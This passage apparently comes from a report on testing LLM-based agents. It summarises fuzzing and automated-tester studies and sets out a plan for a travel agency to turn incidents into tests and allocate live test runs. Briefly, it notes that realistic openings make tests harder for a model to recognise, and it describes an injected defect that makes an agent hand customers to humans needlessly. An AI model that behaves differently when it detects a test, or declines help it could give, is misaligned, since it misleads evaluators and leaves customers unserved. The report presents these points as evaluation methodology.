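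FLARE reported 61 failures, of which 56 were in the agents' behaviour and 5 were crashes. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 61 behavioural failures in addition to the crashes. Of the 56, 25 were problems with an agent's task, 16 with tools, 11 with ending the work and 4 with the order of agents. In one failure, an agent that should have analysed property in Rome used data for Milan. In a video-making application, the last agent could never finish because the settings didn't allow any agent to speak twice in a row.

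The three alternatives found only crashes, between 2 and 6 each, but they couldn't detect wrong answers. FLARE may therefore have found the 56 failures mainly because of its judges rather than its coverage guidance. Researchers could separate the two effects by applying the same judges to logs from the other fuzzers.

The number of failures FLARE reports also depends on the model it uses. It reported 67 behavioural failures with Gemini 3 Pro, more than with GPT-4.1. Hui and colleagues attribute the increase to better reasoning, though some of it could come from chance or false alarms. People checked the specifications GPT-4.1 wrote and found 61 of 64 parts correct. The evidence for the failures themselves is agreement between two models, which is weaker than the developers' confirmations of HarnessTester's bugs.

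Some of FLARE's cases may also be unrealistic. If a failure appears only when the triage agent runs on a model that the company will never use, it may not be worth fixing. Switching the travel assistant to another model is realistic when that model is its backup. The agency could limit the fuzzer to models and settings that customers can encounter.

### Automated testers that play the customer

FLARE needs the source code, but an outside tester may only be able to talk to the agent. *AdaT2* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated tester that learns the agent's rules from conversation. One model plays a customer and asks about the agent's services. Another extracts rules from the replies, such as "all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class", and writes tests that follow each rule and tests that break it. For this rule, one test might change both flights to economy,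 and another might change only the first.

The tester also alters its tests with instructions such as "omit one required input". In one experiment, 126 extracted statements and 91 instructions gave 11,466 possible pairs, but the tester could try only 400. It favours statements unlike those it has already used. It also learns which instructions to favour, based on whether earlier uses produced a usable test and whether the agent passed that test.

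Lin and colleagues had another model compare the tests with the agents' actual rules, which the tester had no access to. In four customer-service settings, between 62.7% and 83.3% of the tests were valid and had an expected result that the rules specified. This was better than an earlier tester, AgentEval, whose range was 47.7% to 68.1%. But in the worst setting, more than a third of the new method's tests still didn't meet both criteria. A team that treated every failed test as a bug would waste time on many that weren't.

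The researchers then put eight faults into the rules of an airline agent and eight into the rules of a retail agent. The new tests detected all eight airline faults and four retail faults. AgentEval detected five airline faults and two retail faults, but it had fewer than a third as many tests, which may explain some of the difference.

A tester that learns from an agent's replies can also learn the agent's mistakes. If the travel assistant tells customers that payments above £1,000 need confirmation, when the limit is £500, the tester may write a test that requires the wrong limit. The agency knows its own rules, so it should check the extracted rules against them before using the tests.

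### When more scenarios don't help

A varied suite can still miss a broken tool if developers look only at its average score. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, had a model write 90 scenarios for an airline agent, three for each of 30 requirements: a routine case, an unusual case and one with a difficult but harmless customer. Yadav then introduced seven defects and counted each as detected if the pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

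The generated suite detected one defect, and a hand-written suite of 50 tasks detected none. Part of the reason is that a defect can directly lower the pass rate by at most b ÷ N, where b is the number of previously passing scenarios that involve the broken part and N is the total number of scenarios. Removing the cancellation tool could affect only eight passing scenarios out of 90, a drop of at most 8.9 percentage points, so it could not cross the ten-point threshold by itself.

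Three of the hand-written tasks that needed the missing tool had previously passed, and its absence caused all three to fail. The overall score still rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because results on other tasks happened to improve. The drop was clear when Yadav looked only at the tasks that involved the tool, but its size is uncertain because two of the three original passes did not recur in later runs.

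Routine cases were the least useful, and a suite of 30 of them detected none of the seven defects. Mixed suites of the same size detected defects six times in 140 trials. Five of those detections were of the same defect, which made the agent transfer customers to a human whenever it could have helped them itself. This is weak evidence for variety in general, but it suggests that unusual cases can expose behaviour that routine requests don't.

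That defect also shows why developers may need both code and a model to judge results. A transfer to a human often leaves the database unchanged, which is also the correct final state when the agent should refuse a request. Code that checked the database therefore showed only a seven-point drop on the airline scenarios, while a model that read the conversations showed a 22-point drop. Yadav used the same model as the agent, the customer and the judge, so all three might share blind spots.

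### Turning incidents into tests

Real requests help with the objection that generated cases are unrealistic. Suppose a customer complains that the assistant charged £890 for an £89 flight. The agency can turn the complaint into a test in five steps:

1. Save the conversation, the tool results, the settings and the name of the model that answered. Replace the customer's personal details with invented ones of the same form.
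2. Connect the assistant to a simulated bank and give it the recorded search result.
3. Write down the correct outcome, which is one charge of £89, not what the assistant did at the time.
4. Run the test on the old version several times to confirm that it fails, then on the corrected version to confirm that it passes. Xiong and colleagues used the same before-and-after check for their 250 historical bugs.
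5. Change one detail at a time, such as the amount, the currency or the input channel, to see how far the problem extends.

If the assistant searches for different dates than it did in the recording, the recorded result no longer fits. A simulated search service that can answer new requests avoids this problem, but it takes more work to build. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* recommends choosing carefully how much to mock. If the model itself made the mistake being tested, the test has to use the live model.

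The agency can also use ordinary records by having the new assistant continue the openings of real conversations, as Williams and colleagues do. These openings should be harder for a model to recognise as tests than invented conversations in which the customer states every detail in one message.

Records contain only the pathways that customers have already taken. Complaints leave out even more, because a customer will probably notice an error but may not notice paying yesterday's higher fare. Developers still have to create the conditions that the records lack.

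### A plan for 500 runs

Suppose the travel agency can afford 500 live runs this month. It should first run cheap tests with mock models to find crashes in the harness. It can then divide the live runs in five steps.

The agency can list the pathways by starting with a graph of agents and tools, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh do, and adding the input channels, backup models, tool failures and rules such as the £500 limit.

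A suite should log which pathways its tests reached. Each log should include the input channel, the model that answered, and the arguments and result of every tool call.

**Rank the gaps by frequency and harm.** The agency doesn't yet know how often each untested pathway fails. It can estimate its exposure, which is the cost if every request on that pathway went wrong:

exposure = requests per month × cost of one failure.

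| Untested pathway | Requests per month | Cost of one failure | Exposure | Live runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking by phone | 8,000 | £20 | £160,000 | 200 |
| Booking with the backup model | 2,000 | £20 | £40,000 | 100 |
| Bank takes payment but the confirmation is lost | 100 | £100 | £10,000 | 50 |
| Search returns yesterday's fares | 500 | £20 | £10,000 | 50 |

The runs in the last column are proportional to the square root of the exposure. If n runs all pass, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3/n, so the monthly cost should be below about 3 × exposure ÷ n. This allocation minimises the total of these limits. Here the square roots are 400, 200, 100 and 100, and dividing 400 runs in those proportions gives a total of £4,800. Dividing them equally, or in proportion to exposure, would give £6,600.

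The £4,800 is only a planning figure, because the test requests may not resemble real ones and the total combines four separate 95% limits. Money is also a poor measure of some harms. If the assistant could show one customer's passport details to another, the agency should set a minimum number of tests for that pathway, however rarely it is used.

The agency can trigger rare pathways deliberately. It can play recorded calls in different voices through its real telephone line, or make the main model return an error and check that the backup answered. A simulated bank can take the money and drop the confirmation, and a fault injector can replace today's fares with yesterday's. If the log shows that the planned condition never occurred, the run doesn't count towards that pathway.

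The 200 phone runs should each use a different request. The agency can use 55 of its remaining 100 runs to run each of the 11 combination tests five times, and the other 45 to repeat failures and see whether they are consistent. It should also check the judge.

Code should check facts such as whether the bank took £89 exactly once. A model can judge whether the assistant explained a problem honestly, but a person should read every failure and a sample of the passes. If the person reads 50 passes and finds five wrong, the agency needs a better judge before it can rely on a result with no failures.

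If the assistant charges twice in the third payment run, the agency already knows it has to fix the problem and can save the other 47 runs for testing a corrected version. The agency then adds the failed case to the permanent suite, and it ranks the gaps again whenever it adds a tool or changes its backup model.
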